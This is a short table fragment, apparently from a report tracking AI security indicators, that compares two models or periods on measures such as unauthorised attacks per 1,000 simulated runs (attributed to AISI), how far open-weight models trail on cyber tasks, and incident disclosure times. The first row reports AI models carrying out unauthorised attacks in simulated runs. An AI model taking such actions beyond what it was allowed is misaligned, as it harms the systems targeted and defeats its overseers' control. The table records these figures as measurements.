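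| Unauthorised attacks per 1,000 simulated runs (AISI) | 63, GPT-5.6 Sol | 292, GPT-6 Astra | Worse |
| Months by which open-weight models trail on cyber tasks (AISI) | 6 to 10 | 4 to 7 | Worse |
| Share of reported faults fixed | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Security level of model weights | No outside rating | No outside rating | Unknown |
| Days from incident to disclosure | No comparable figure | 5 to about 90 | Unknown |
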